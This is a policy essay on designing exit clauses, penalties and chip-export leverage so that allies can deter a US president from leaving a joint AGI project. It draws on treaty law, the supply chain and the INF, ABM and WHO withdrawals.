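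The simplest way to delay an exit is to forbid it before a fixed date. The Paris climate agreement barred members from giving notice for its first three years and then required a year's notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. The United States was out for 107 days. When Trump left again in 2025, the three-year bar had expired, so the exit took about a year.

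Trump could have left the Paris Agreement faster the first time by withdrawing from its parent treaty, the UN climate convention, which required only a year's notice. Helfer (2019) points out in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that, under the Paris Agreement, a country that leaves the convention also leaves the agreement. A joint AGI project would probably rest on several linked agreements about funding, staff and data centres, and each would need the same barrier to withdrawal.

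A date is also a poor guide to when the danger will come, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so drafters could tie withdrawal to an event instead. The 1949 Geneva Conventions normally let a state leave a year after giving notice, but a state at war cannot leave until after peace and the return of prisoners. An AGI treaty could similarly delay withdrawal while the project is training a large model, or until inspectors confirm that the departing state has deleted its copies. Inspectors could check a known data centre, but they could not prove that no copy existed elsewhere. Under MacAskill's draft treaty in Forethought's proposal, an expert committee decides when the project has reached AGI if members disagree. If exit rights depended on that decision, a president would have a strong reason to pressure the experts.

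A long notice period before withdrawal removes surprise and gives the allies time to prepare. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the theory that long notice encourages states to join by reducing sudden opportunism. Koremenos found that governments tend to use longer notice periods when members might be tempted to cheat one another. They tend to set longer periods during which no member can give notice when a government might later regret its promise, as Helfer reports. A joint AGI project would have both problems, so it would have good reason to combine a long notice period with a long bar on giving notice.

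But the government that is leaving can use the notice period too. It could buy chips, hire the project's engineers and learn as much as possible from the research while it was still a member in good standing. The allies could respond by limiting its access from the day it gave notice. The treaty would need to allow this explicitly, since otherwise the allies would be violating it.

### Terms that take something from the state that leaves

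Some treaty duties can continue after a country withdraws. Investment treaties, in which governments promise to treat foreign investors fairly, often protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after a government leaves. An AGI treaty could similarly keep a departing government bound by a promise not to use the project's models against members or its own people. The allies could then object under international law for decades, but they would no longer have votes or inspectors in the project, and the president could ignore their objections.

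Duties that survive withdrawal can even help the government that leaves. *Strategized Exit* (Wu 2024), a study of 473 investment treaties, argues that long survival periods may benefit host countries whose reputations have improved, which is the opposite of what the clauses were meant to do. A likely reason is that existing investors keep their protection and so have less reason to take their money out. If the allies' duty to supply chips also survived an American exit, the United States would keep receiving chips and lose only the obligations it disliked. The surviving duties would therefore have to bind only the member that left.

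Forfeiting equity may be a lighter penalty than it looks, because the shares are worth only what the project can earn. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would own 52% of the project and could lose its whole stake by leaving. But if it left with a copy of the models and half the computers, the project might earn very little, and the forfeited shares would then be worth little too.

A cash deposit outside the United States would keep its value. The treaty could require the money to go to a charity if the United States left, so the allies would have no reason to provoke an exit to collect it. But Congress would have to provide the money, and would probably balk at a sum large enough to deter withdrawal. A president could also retaliate by freezing the allies' assets in the United States.

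Finally, the organisation could own the models, as MacAskill proposes. If it licensed them to members, a state that left would lose its licence. American companies that kept selling the technology could then face lawsuits in Europe, Japan and South Korea, and those countries could keep the products out of their markets. That would hurt a company with customers abroad much more than a president who wanted to use the system at home. US law already lets the federal government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission, and the owner can sue for compensation but cannot stop the use.

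### Cutting off chips

The allies' best means of pressure lies outside the treaty. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how the American technology industry depends on chipmaking machines, optics, materials, wafers and advanced memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. A few of the companies that supply these are especially hard to replace. Nobody has tried a complete cut-off, so the timings here are rough estimates.

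| Country | Companies | What they supply | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML | The only machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips | Within months for factories that need parts and repairs; after a year or more for new factories |
| Germany | Zeiss, Trumpf | Mirrors and lasers for ASML's machines | Once ASML had used up its stocks |
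| Japan | Tokyo Electron, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Ajinomoto | Wafer-coating machines, light-sensitive chemicals, wafers, insulating film for chip packages | Within weeks or months for chemicals and film |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy | Within months |

The most important chip manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which MacAskill leaves out of the founding group. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, so it would be unlikely to join a boycott. But TSMC needs ASML's machines and Japanese chemicals too, so the founders could slow its production for American customers without Taiwan's consent, though this would badly hurt Taiwan.

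A smaller dispute suggests that a single ally acting alone would achieve little. In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used in chips and displays. South Korean companies drew on their stocks, found other suppliers, including a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and began making more of one chemical at home. Their factories kept running. This was not a full test, because Japan went on granting some licences.

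The United States could also retaliate. ASML makes important parts of its light source in San Diego, and American export rules apply to some foreign equipment made with American technology. If the United States withheld those parts, ASML would soon have to stop building new machines for anyone. Brookings expects Washington to respond even to a mild effort at independence by restricting AI chips, tightening cloud contracts or using its security relationships. Japan's main project for robotics models, Noetra, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors. In June 2026, an American order barring foreigners from two of Anthropic's models led the company to suspend them for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings argues that middle powers should not treat their place in the supply chain as leverage, because doing so would invite a confrontation.

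New American factories are weakening the allies' position, but slowly. TSMC makes advanced Nvidia chips in Arizona, and Intel makes its own most advanced chips there. Micron, an American company, competes with SK Hynix and Samsung in high-bandwidth memory but has made most of its supply in Asia. These factories reduce the risk from a war over Taiwan, but they use the same Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals as the Taiwanese ones.

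Installed chips are a bigger problem for the allies, because AI chips work for years after delivery and the Dutch and South Korean governments can't take them back. If the project had been doubling its computing power every year, then one year after a complete cut-off the United States would have half the computing power it would otherwise have had. That would be a serious handicap in a race with China, but it might not matter much to a president who already had enough chips to train and run AGI. Forethought accepts that American dependence on ASML and TSMC could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI.

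### Whether the allies would carry out the threat

Cutting off American customers would cost ASML, Tokyo Electron and SK Hynix a great deal of money. A threat is meant to prevent something, as Schelling observed, so once it has failed, the side that made it has much less reason to carry it out. A president might therefore doubt the allies' threat. But an American government with sole control of AGI could threaten the allies' independence, which gives them another reason to withhold chips, since doing so would slow that government down as well as punish it.

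Schelling recommended dividing a large threat into small ones. For example, someone who might kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step towards the dog. The allies could license exports of machines and memory for three months at a time and delay one shipment whenever the United States broke a rule. Small penalties would be easier to carry out than a boycott, and each one would make the next more believable. They would also begin while the project was still buying chips, when the allies had the most influence.

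In Forethought's proposal, MacAskill lists more drastic threats, including selling to China instead, banning citizens from working on American projects, and attacking data centres. He thinks these look far-fetched now but would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close and that whoever lacked it might lose all power. The same belief would make the United States willing to accept much larger losses. MacAskill uses this to explain why it might join a project that required large sacrifices, but the United States might equally accept such losses to leave one.

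### Analysis: an illustrative exit calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the United States would get 90% of what the joint project would have earned if it left, and 52%, its share of the equity, if it stayed. Leaving would also cost it $500 billion in lost chips and $400 billion in lost trust, meaning worse terms from the allies on trade, defence and other matters. The United States gains by leaving if what it could get alone exceeds the combined value of the forfeited equity, the lost chips and the lost trust.

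| Billions of dollars | AGI looks distant | AGI looks likely | AGI looks imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the joint project | 1,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| What the United States could get alone | 900 | 2,700 | 18,000 |
| Forfeited equity | 520 | 1,560 | 10,400 |
| Lost chips | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Lost trust | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Net result of leaving | −520 | +240 | +6,700 |

At first the penalties work, and leaving would make the United States $520 billion worse off. Once the project is worth more than about $2.4 trillion, the country would gain by leaving. The forfeited equity grows with the project, but the value the United States could get alone grows faster, and the other two costs stay fixed. Doubling both of them would raise the break-even point only to about $4.7 trillion. If the president thought there was an even chance that the allies would impose those two costs, the break-even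 point would fall to about $1.2 trillion.

Keeping the two costs constant probably overstates the allies' leverage, because the United States would have more chips in place as AGI approached and might need its partners' goodwill less once it had AGI. But frightened allies might do things that cost far more than $900 billion.

The result depends much more on how much of the project's value the United States could get alone. If it could get only 55%, the break-even point would be $30 trillion. At 52% or less, the United States would never gain by leaving, however valuable the project became. A fixed penalty eventually becomes too small to deter withdrawal, but if the system loses much of its value without the allies, the loss from leaving grows as the system improves. Split keys and computers abroad are meant to create that dependence, but they would work only if they could withstand a determined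 government.

### Analysis: what happens during a year's notice

The gain could also grow a lot between a president giving notice and the exit taking effect. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR estimated in November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

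At that rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so by the end of a 12-month notice period they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. After 18 months' notice, the time horizon would be 32 times its starting length. The trend could slow, and a tenfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model ten times as valuable. But penalties that negotiators thought severe could look small before the notice period was half over.

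The length of the notice period is a difficult choice. A long period gives the allies more time to prepare, and a new president may take office before it ends, but the American government can keep learning from the project while its reward for leaving grows. A short period lets a president leave before the allies have reacted. Drafters could reduce the problem by tying the penalties to the project's value on the day the exit takes effect, and by stopping chip deliveries and access to new models on the day notice is given. A president who expected AGI within the year might still leave without giving notice.

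### Who would pay when a president leaves

The calculation so far treats the United States as if it were one person, but a president who wanted personal power would weigh personal gains and losses. If leaving cost the country $900 billion in lost chips and trust, the loss would be roughly $2,600 for each American, which the president would hardly notice. In return, the president would gain sole control of AGI, without needing any foreign government's consent. This is the most serious objection to relying on national costs, because the leader whom the allies most need to restrain is also the one who cares least about those costs.

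Harm to the country can still hurt a president politically. Fearon's idea of "tying hands" depends on "audience costs", the penalties that people at home impose on a leader who breaks a commitment. In April 2025 Trump paused most of his new tariffs for 90 days after US government bond prices fell sharply. A president seeking a second term, or whose party faces an election, has reason to avoid a similar shock. A president in a second term has less reason, and one who planned to stay in power regardless of elections would have very little.

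A president who withdrew from the agreement could not build AGI alone. Engineers have to run the data centres, companies have to supply them, officials have to sign the orders, and Congress has to provide the money. The allies could aim their penalties at these people instead of the country as a whole. They could announce in advance that any company operating the models after an unlawful exit would lose access to their markets, and that officials who took part would face travel bans and frozen bank accounts. Investors would lose money as soon as a withdrawal looked likely, and many voters would see the effect in their pensions. All these people would have a reason to resist withdrawal even if they did not care about the allies.

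Some people and companies facing penalties for a US withdrawal might still favor it. American unions helped bring about the US withdrawal from the International Labour Organization in the 1970s, as Helfer notes, and a company that expected an exclusive government contract might lobby for the US to leave an AGI project. The president could also protect officials from prosecution and compensate companies for lost sales abroad. Personal penalties would work best against people with other job options, such as engineers whom any AI company would hire.

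This reply also weakens as AI takes over the work of engineers and officials. Penalties aimed at them would therefore have to apply early, from the first unauthorised copy of a model or the first order to move equipment, while the project still depended on thousands of staff. But a patient president would stay in the project and on good terms with the allies until AI could do the work of those staff.

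## The case against giving allies a hold on the project

Giving allies votes and making it hard for the US to leave the project would restrain a president who had the support of Congress and most voters, as well as one who wanted to be a dictator, so Americans have good reason to be wary of both measures. Many people in allied countries are also wary of a joint project, because it would tie them to a US government they no longer trust.

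### Accountability to American voters

Giving allies a hold on the project would give power over it to foreign officials, whom American voters can't remove as they can a president. Under MacAskill's rules, any four allied founders could block a major decision. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, with a little over 90 million people between them, could stop the deployment of a model that the president, Congress and most of 340 million Americans wanted. NATO also needs its members' agreement to act, but if they refuse, the United States can still use its own forces. If allies blocked the AGI project, the United States would have no second AGI system to fall back on, because members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project.

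Critics of international organisations made the general argument before AGI was a political issue. The law professor Jeremy Rabkin argued in *Law without Nations?* (2005) that constitutional government depends on sovereign states, because citizens can hold lawmakers accountable only in such states. Julian Ku and John Yoo, who think a president can withdraw the US from NATO unilaterally, worried in *Taming Globalization* (2012) about giving government power to international officials whom Americans do not elect or control.

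The United States once gave an ally a veto over a decisive weapon. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented to its use against Japan in July 1945. Roosevelt had not asked Congress to approve the agreement, and when Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper learned of the veto in 1947, they insisted on ending it. By January 1948, Britain needed American help far more than the United States needed British physicists, and it gave up the veto in a deal that gave it access to some American technical information.

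Public approval by Congress would answer part of the senators' complaint, but it would not help a later president and Congress who thought the bargain was bad. All treaties and statutes bind successors to some extent, but a new majority can repeal a statute, and presidents can leave most treaties. Americans could not remove a shut-off switch in Japan by electing a new government. MacAskill's interim terms could also last until 2045. If a president signed the treaty in 2027, Americans would vote in five presidential elections before the members had to agree on permanent terms.

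American courts might not enforce the allies' votes either. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court considered decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, had made after the United States joined. It refused to treat some of them as binding American law. The judges thought that doing so would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body. Congress could reduce the problem by passing a statute that requires allied consent, but opponents could then challenge the statute.

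The accountability objection is strong while elections work, but much weaker if a president has used AGI to make them meaningless, which is what the allied veto is meant to prevent. One compromise would require either the allies' consent or an act of Congress before the project's models could be used inside the United States. Congress and the president could then overrule the allies together, but the president could not act alone. The allies would probably refuse to extend this rule to uses that threatened them.

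### Delay and theft

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that an international body could run a competitive AGI project. Such organisations are often slow, and none runs a leading AI effort. If AI advances very quickly, he expects many decisions to depend on the judgement of whoever is in charge, as they do in a military campaign. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks a rival's models could handle would grow by nearly half during a two-month wait for allied approval.

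Forethought warns that a joint project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, which could cause it to fall behind competitors or make incompetent decisions about dangerous systems. MacAskill would limit this problem by letting the United States decide routine matters alone. He also wants the project to be able to pause for months at dangerous moments, so some delay is intended. But deploying a model is a major decision, so a model that could repair American power stations during a cyberattack might have to wait for a vote. An emergency exception would help, though a president who wanted to bypass the allies would be tempted to declare an emergency.

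More members would also give spies more people and buildings to target. If each of the nine founders had an independent 2% chance of leaking the project's research in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17%. The physicist Klaus Fuchs went to Los Alamos with the British mission and gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb. But Theodore Hall, an American at Los Alamos, also gave the Soviets details of the bomb, so leaving the British out would not have kept the secret.

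It is also unclear whether one large project would be more secure than several smaller ones. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that a single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on securing them, but would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and try harder.

### How a joint monopoly could strengthen the president

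Hadshar and Davidson's main objection is to centralising AGI development at all. Competing developers have the expertise to spot wrongdoing in one another's systems and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good models widely to keep their customers, which makes it harder for a small group to keep the best AI to itself. A single project would lose both checks. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Hadshar and Davidson think secret loyalties would be easier to build into its models, with fewer outside experts able to find them.

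Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good. A well-designed project could have checks on its power, but they have seen no plan that looks robust enough, and they ask what would stop the project from ignoring those checks once it was powerful. Competition gives customers some protection, because they can leave a company that mistreats them. A monopoly could be required to share its models, but that policy would be easier to reverse than competition between companies.

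MacAskill's draft treaty might give a president even more control over rival developers than it seems to. Members may train a model outside the project using more than 10²⁷ computing operations only if the project gives permission and inspectors check that the model will not be able to automate much AI research. Granting permission is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently decide these cases with its own votes. A president could approve a run by a friendly American company and refuse one by a company that had criticised the White House. Adding these permissions to the list of major decisions would fix this problem.

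Forethought concedes that its plan would concentrate power more than regulated private development would. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar also accept that a consortium would be harder for outsiders to pressure. If one country built AGI alone, others could try to get access to the model by threatening war or a cutoff of chipmaking equipment. Those threats are less likely to work against a consortium, which would be stronger, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential opponents outside. A president who gained control of a joint project could therefore face less resistance than one who controlled a national project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises the related worry that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state.

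MacAskill and Hadshar reply that if one member's government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it from inside. They also expect a government to take over any private company that gets close to AGI, probably in haste and without involving allies. If they are right, the likely alternative to a joint project is a takeover by one government rather than continued private competition, and the joint project would be better. Hadshar was less sure in the earlier note with Davidson, where they argued that governments could protect their security interests through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies.

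The reply is fairly convincing when the alternative is a national project. It is much less convincing when several companies could stay independent, because the allies would have to express their opposition through votes in an organisation where the United States has a majority. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a design that would keep more of the benefits of competition. The central project would do only the initial training and safety tests. It would have to share models almost as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Experts outside the government could then keep examining the technology.

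Bostrom would rather keep AGI in companies that people and governments worldwide can invest in. The US government would promise not to nationalise them, and wealthy and powerful shareholders, many of them American, would have a personal reason to hold it to that promise. Some of the data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort. But a later president could break this promise too. Bostrom admits that AGI companies might be more vulnerable to seizure than arms manufacturers, since they would make enormous profits, employ few people and perhaps be blamed for mass unemployment.

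### A partnership without the United States

Other critics want the allies to build their own AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with a lot of talent, data and computers but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. It leaves open which countries would join. Its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Oxford, the Mila institute in Montreal and the Paris Peace Forum.

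They think these countries otherwise have two bad options. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces fall behind.

The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Known computing clusters in the other six G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the cluster to run it $20.6 billion, which a group of countries could afford. They admit that these estimates are unreliable, and a leading lab also has to pay for many experiments and failed runs.

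They are more optimistic about talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure counts everyone in the group whom the partnership could try to recruit, including a Canadian who has spent 20 years in California, so it is weak evidence of how many would move.

The partnership would have a few main research centres, with other computers spread among the members. Countries would contribute money, equipment or staff and receive licences to use the models. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily management to appointed leaders. Abecassis and colleagues don't expect the partnership to match American spending. They would have it focus on new methods and on reliable AI for industries that need to trust it. They argue that it would give its members more bargaining power even if it never took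 the lead.

Progress since then has been slow. Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories", each with over 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The EU didn't open bidding until July 2026, for up to seven sites, and Brookings reports that the first should start around mid-2028. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, notes that only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion was committed and the chips would still be American.

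### Leicht's $500 billion project

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks most plans for sovereign AI are far too small. He made this case in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), shortly after an American order led Anthropic to suspend its best models. He argues that if the best AI becomes essential to a country's security and Washington can cut it off at any time, a model several months behind will not be enough. He estimates that a serious attempt at sovereign AI would cost about $500 billion over four years.

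| Item | Cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Keeping public support, for example through energy subsidies and payments to host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computers until the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

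The EU, Canada and Australia would start the project. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. He expects Washington to try to buy off individual members, so each member would have to commit most of its money and staff in a way it could not easily reverse. Experienced AI researchers would run the project like a private company, and a senior official from each country would deal with that country's government.

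The project would still need Nvidia's chips. If the United States blocked their sale, members would withhold the machines and materials that American AI depends on. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield" and hopes it would lead Nvidia to lobby the White House on the project's behalf. He admits this is a very risky bet.

Leicht describes himself as a sceptic and says readers can take his essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that the idea is absurd. He does not expect governments to try it, and prefers deals that secure access to American models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) summarises his wider view that the drive for AI sovereignty is a miscalibrated reflex. He is therefore a more useful source on what independence would require than on whether allies should pursue it.

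A new European effort is tiny by comparison. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The non-profit will combine public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at just over €1 billion, roughly a quarter of 1% of Leicht's budget. Work should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

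### How much independence is possible

Siyi Liu, of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, considers complete self-reliance in AI an illusion. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Liu warns that pursuing it can turn ordinary trade into a weapon, as in Japan's 2019 dispute with South Korea over chip materials. Liu prefers small coalitions in which each country supplies something the others need. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies make different parts of the light-based components used with advanced AI chips.

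Brookings also thinks that no middle power can match the United States in every part of AI, from minerals to models. It recommends that these countries pool large training runs and computers but each build their own applications, mainly for factories, hospitals, power grids and other places where it matters who controls the system. Governments could support this by promising to buy the applications. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, 200 times the public money planned for the gigafactories.

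These critics disagree with the Blueprint less than the word "self-reliance" suggests. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership would run on American chips, and so does Leicht. The dispute is over whether the allies should try to build models as good as the best American ones. Brookings thinks a serious effort in industrial AI alone would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. On present budgets, the allies seem unable to match the best American models but able to fund a smaller project that keeps essential services running during a cut-off.

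Washington might object even to the smaller project. Brookings points out that the rule against "duplicative initiatives" in the draft State Department letter on Pax Silica is broad enough to cover a purely allied effort with no connection to China.

### Analysis: a rival or a bargaining position

A separate allied project would protect different people than a joint one would. If it succeeded, countries such as Germany or Canada could defend their networks and run their economies without a US president's permission. The project could also employ American researchers who refused to work for the White House, and its experts might recognise signs that an American model had been tampered with. But the allies would have no vote on how the US government used AI against Americans. A president could also cite the rival project as a reason to move faster and accept fewer checks at home.

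A rival project that was far behind would do little even for the allies. Leicht thinks his project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch if things went well. If the United States reached AGI before then, the allies would have spent their money and much of their influence on a project that was not ready. A joint project would give them some say from the start, as long as the president kept to the agreement.

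Threatening to build a rival project could be more useful to allies than building one. Forethought's newsletter version of MacAskill's proposal includes his suggestion that allies threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" if Washington refuses to share control. European governments backed Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners. It now has most of the market, but it took about three decades to overtake Boeing. An allied AI project would have to look like a threat to American dominance much sooner, and a laboratory with €1 billion does not.

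The allies could also use up their leverage. Under Leicht's shield, they would rely on their chipmaking equipment to protect their own supply of Nvidia chips. If they had already cut off equipment exports in a dispute over those chips, they could not threaten to do so again to keep a president in a joint project.

MacAskill's plan has a similar problem, since the allies would have to stop their own frontier training when they joined. They would give up their alternative just as they began to depend on American promises. After a few years, their researchers might have moved to the project and their computers would be out of date. A treaty could let them keep a research team and enough computers to restart, with the right to resume training as soon as the United States broke the rules. That would cost more and weaken the monopoly that MacAskill wants so that the project can slow down at dangerous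 moments, but a president would know that the allies could go back to training their own models.

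## What past American withdrawals cost

Penalties for leaving a joint AGI project would deter a president only if the president expected them to hurt. Most earlier American withdrawals did the United States little harm that anyone has measured, which is discouraging for the allies. But presidents have mostly left agreements that the country could leave without losing much. In 2026 President Trump threatened to leave NATO, a much more valuable agreement, but he had not done so by early December.

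### The INF Treaty, 2019

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing or testing ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. It had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

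In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. By 2017 they said Russia had deployed it. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres and accused the United States of violations of its own, such as building missile-defence launchers in Romania that could also fire cruise missiles. Obama stayed in the treaty and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. In late 2017 Congress authorised research on an American missile of the banned type, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody tested it.

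Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. European governments wanted more time, and on 4 December the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to comply. NATO's foreign ministers declared the same day that Russia was violating the treaty. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. NATO said its members fully supported the decision. Russia then suspended the treaty too, and it ended on 2 August. Some European ministers said they regretted losing it, but no ally penalised the United States.

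Because the United States accused Russia of a material breach of the INF Treaty, it stopped applying the treaty at once instead of waiting for the notice period to end. A president who wanted to leave an AGI project quickly would therefore have a reason to accuse an ally of breaking the agreement. In 2019 the other NATO members agreed that Russia had cheated, but they would be much harder to persuade that an ally such as the Netherlands had.

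Democrats in Congress tried to withhold money for the new missiles. The defence act of December 2019 barred the Pentagon from spending that year's money on buying or deploying them but allowed research and tests. The restriction was weak because the Pentagon had no missile ready to buy. Congress did not formally oppose the withdrawal.

The Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the INF Treaty ended. Russia offered a moratorium on deployments in Europe, which NATO rejected because Russia had already deployed its 9M729 missile. In 2024 the United States took a launcher for ground-launched cruise missiles to the Philippines and agreed with Germany to station some of these missiles there. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it said it no longer considered itself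 bound by its moratorium.

According to the United States, Russia was already breaking the treaty, so it is hard to say how much of this the withdrawal caused. The added danger also falls mostly on European allies, because missiles with these ranges can reach Berlin or Warsaw from western Russia but not New York. The United States gained the freedom to build weapons it wanted, mainly against China. A president has very little reason to stay in a treaty when leaving it mainly endangers allies.

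### The ABM Treaty, 2002

On 13 December 2001, George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, although Russia had not broken it. The treaty limited each side's defences against long-range missiles, and Bush wanted to build defences against countries such as North Korea.

The immediate reaction was mild. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, before the notice period had ended, he and Bush signed a new treaty to reduce deployed nuclear warheads. The day after the ABM Treaty lapsed in June, Russia renounced START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. But START II had never taken effect, so the United States lost only the prospect of that ban.

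A more serious consequence may have come much later. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway. Even if Putin was telling the truth, he presented them 16 years after Bush gave notice and nine years after Bush left office. Allies who want to deter a president would need penalties that take effect much sooner.

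### The January 2026 withdrawals

On 7 January 2026 Trump told government departments to withdraw from 66 international bodies, after a review he had ordered in February 2025. His memorandum instructed American officials but did not itself give anyone notice of withdrawal. Just Security points out that, for bodies connected to the United Nations, the memorandum defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them. Many of these bodies, such as UN Women, are parts of the UN and have no separate membership to give up.

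The climate convention does have an exit procedure, which requires written notice. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, seven weeks after the memorandum, so it legally remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

The withdrawal list is long but leaves out most of the organisations in which the United States has a vote. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, the political scientists who compiled the main dataset on withdrawals, note in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations. Only a handful of these are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the State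 Department and other agencies may have resisted leaving the organisations where the United States has formal influence. If so, the government gave up the memberships it valued least.

The climate convention was the most important agreement on the list, but the United States had stopped taking part before it withdrew. In 2025 it skipped key meetings and did not submit a required emissions report. The United States may therefore behave much the same outside the convention as it did inside, according to Just Security.

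Stiell (2026), in *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy*, predicted that the decision would harm American jobs and living standards. Simon Stiell runs the convention's secretariat, so he has an interest in discouraging exits, and the harm he describes comes from wildfires, floods and storms, which depend on global emissions. Nevitt and Patel instead expect the United States to lose influence, with China and the European Union writing the rules on emissions reporting and climate aid. That is more plausible, but such a loss builds up over years and is hard to trace to one decision, so a president can easily ignore it.

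### The World Health Organization

The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) has no exit clause. When Congress authorised the United States to join in 1948, its joint resolution reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations in full for the WHO's current fiscal year. The other members accepted the United States on those terms.

In July 2020, Trump first gave notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, and Trump restarted it on 20 January 2025. The UN counted the required year's notice from 22 January, and the American government declared the exit complete on 22 January 2026.

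The United States had met the first condition but not the second. When the year ended, it owed about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. American officials said the 1948 resolution did not require payment before leaving. That reading is strained, since the resolution allows withdrawal "provided" the country pays, but the WHO had no way to collect the money and nobody in Washington forced the administration to pay. The condition had been in statute for 77 years and did not delay the exit, whereas a deposit paid in advance would have been harder to ignore.

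Most of the visible harm from the US withdrawal from the WHO has so far fallen on the WHO itself, which cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The United States lost its vote on the organisation's policies, and it may learn about some foreign outbreaks later than it would as a member. Such a delay could be extremely damaging in a pandemic, but whoever is president at the time, not necessarily the president who withdrew, would have to deal with it.

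| Agreement | Notice period | Notice given | Exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Six months | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
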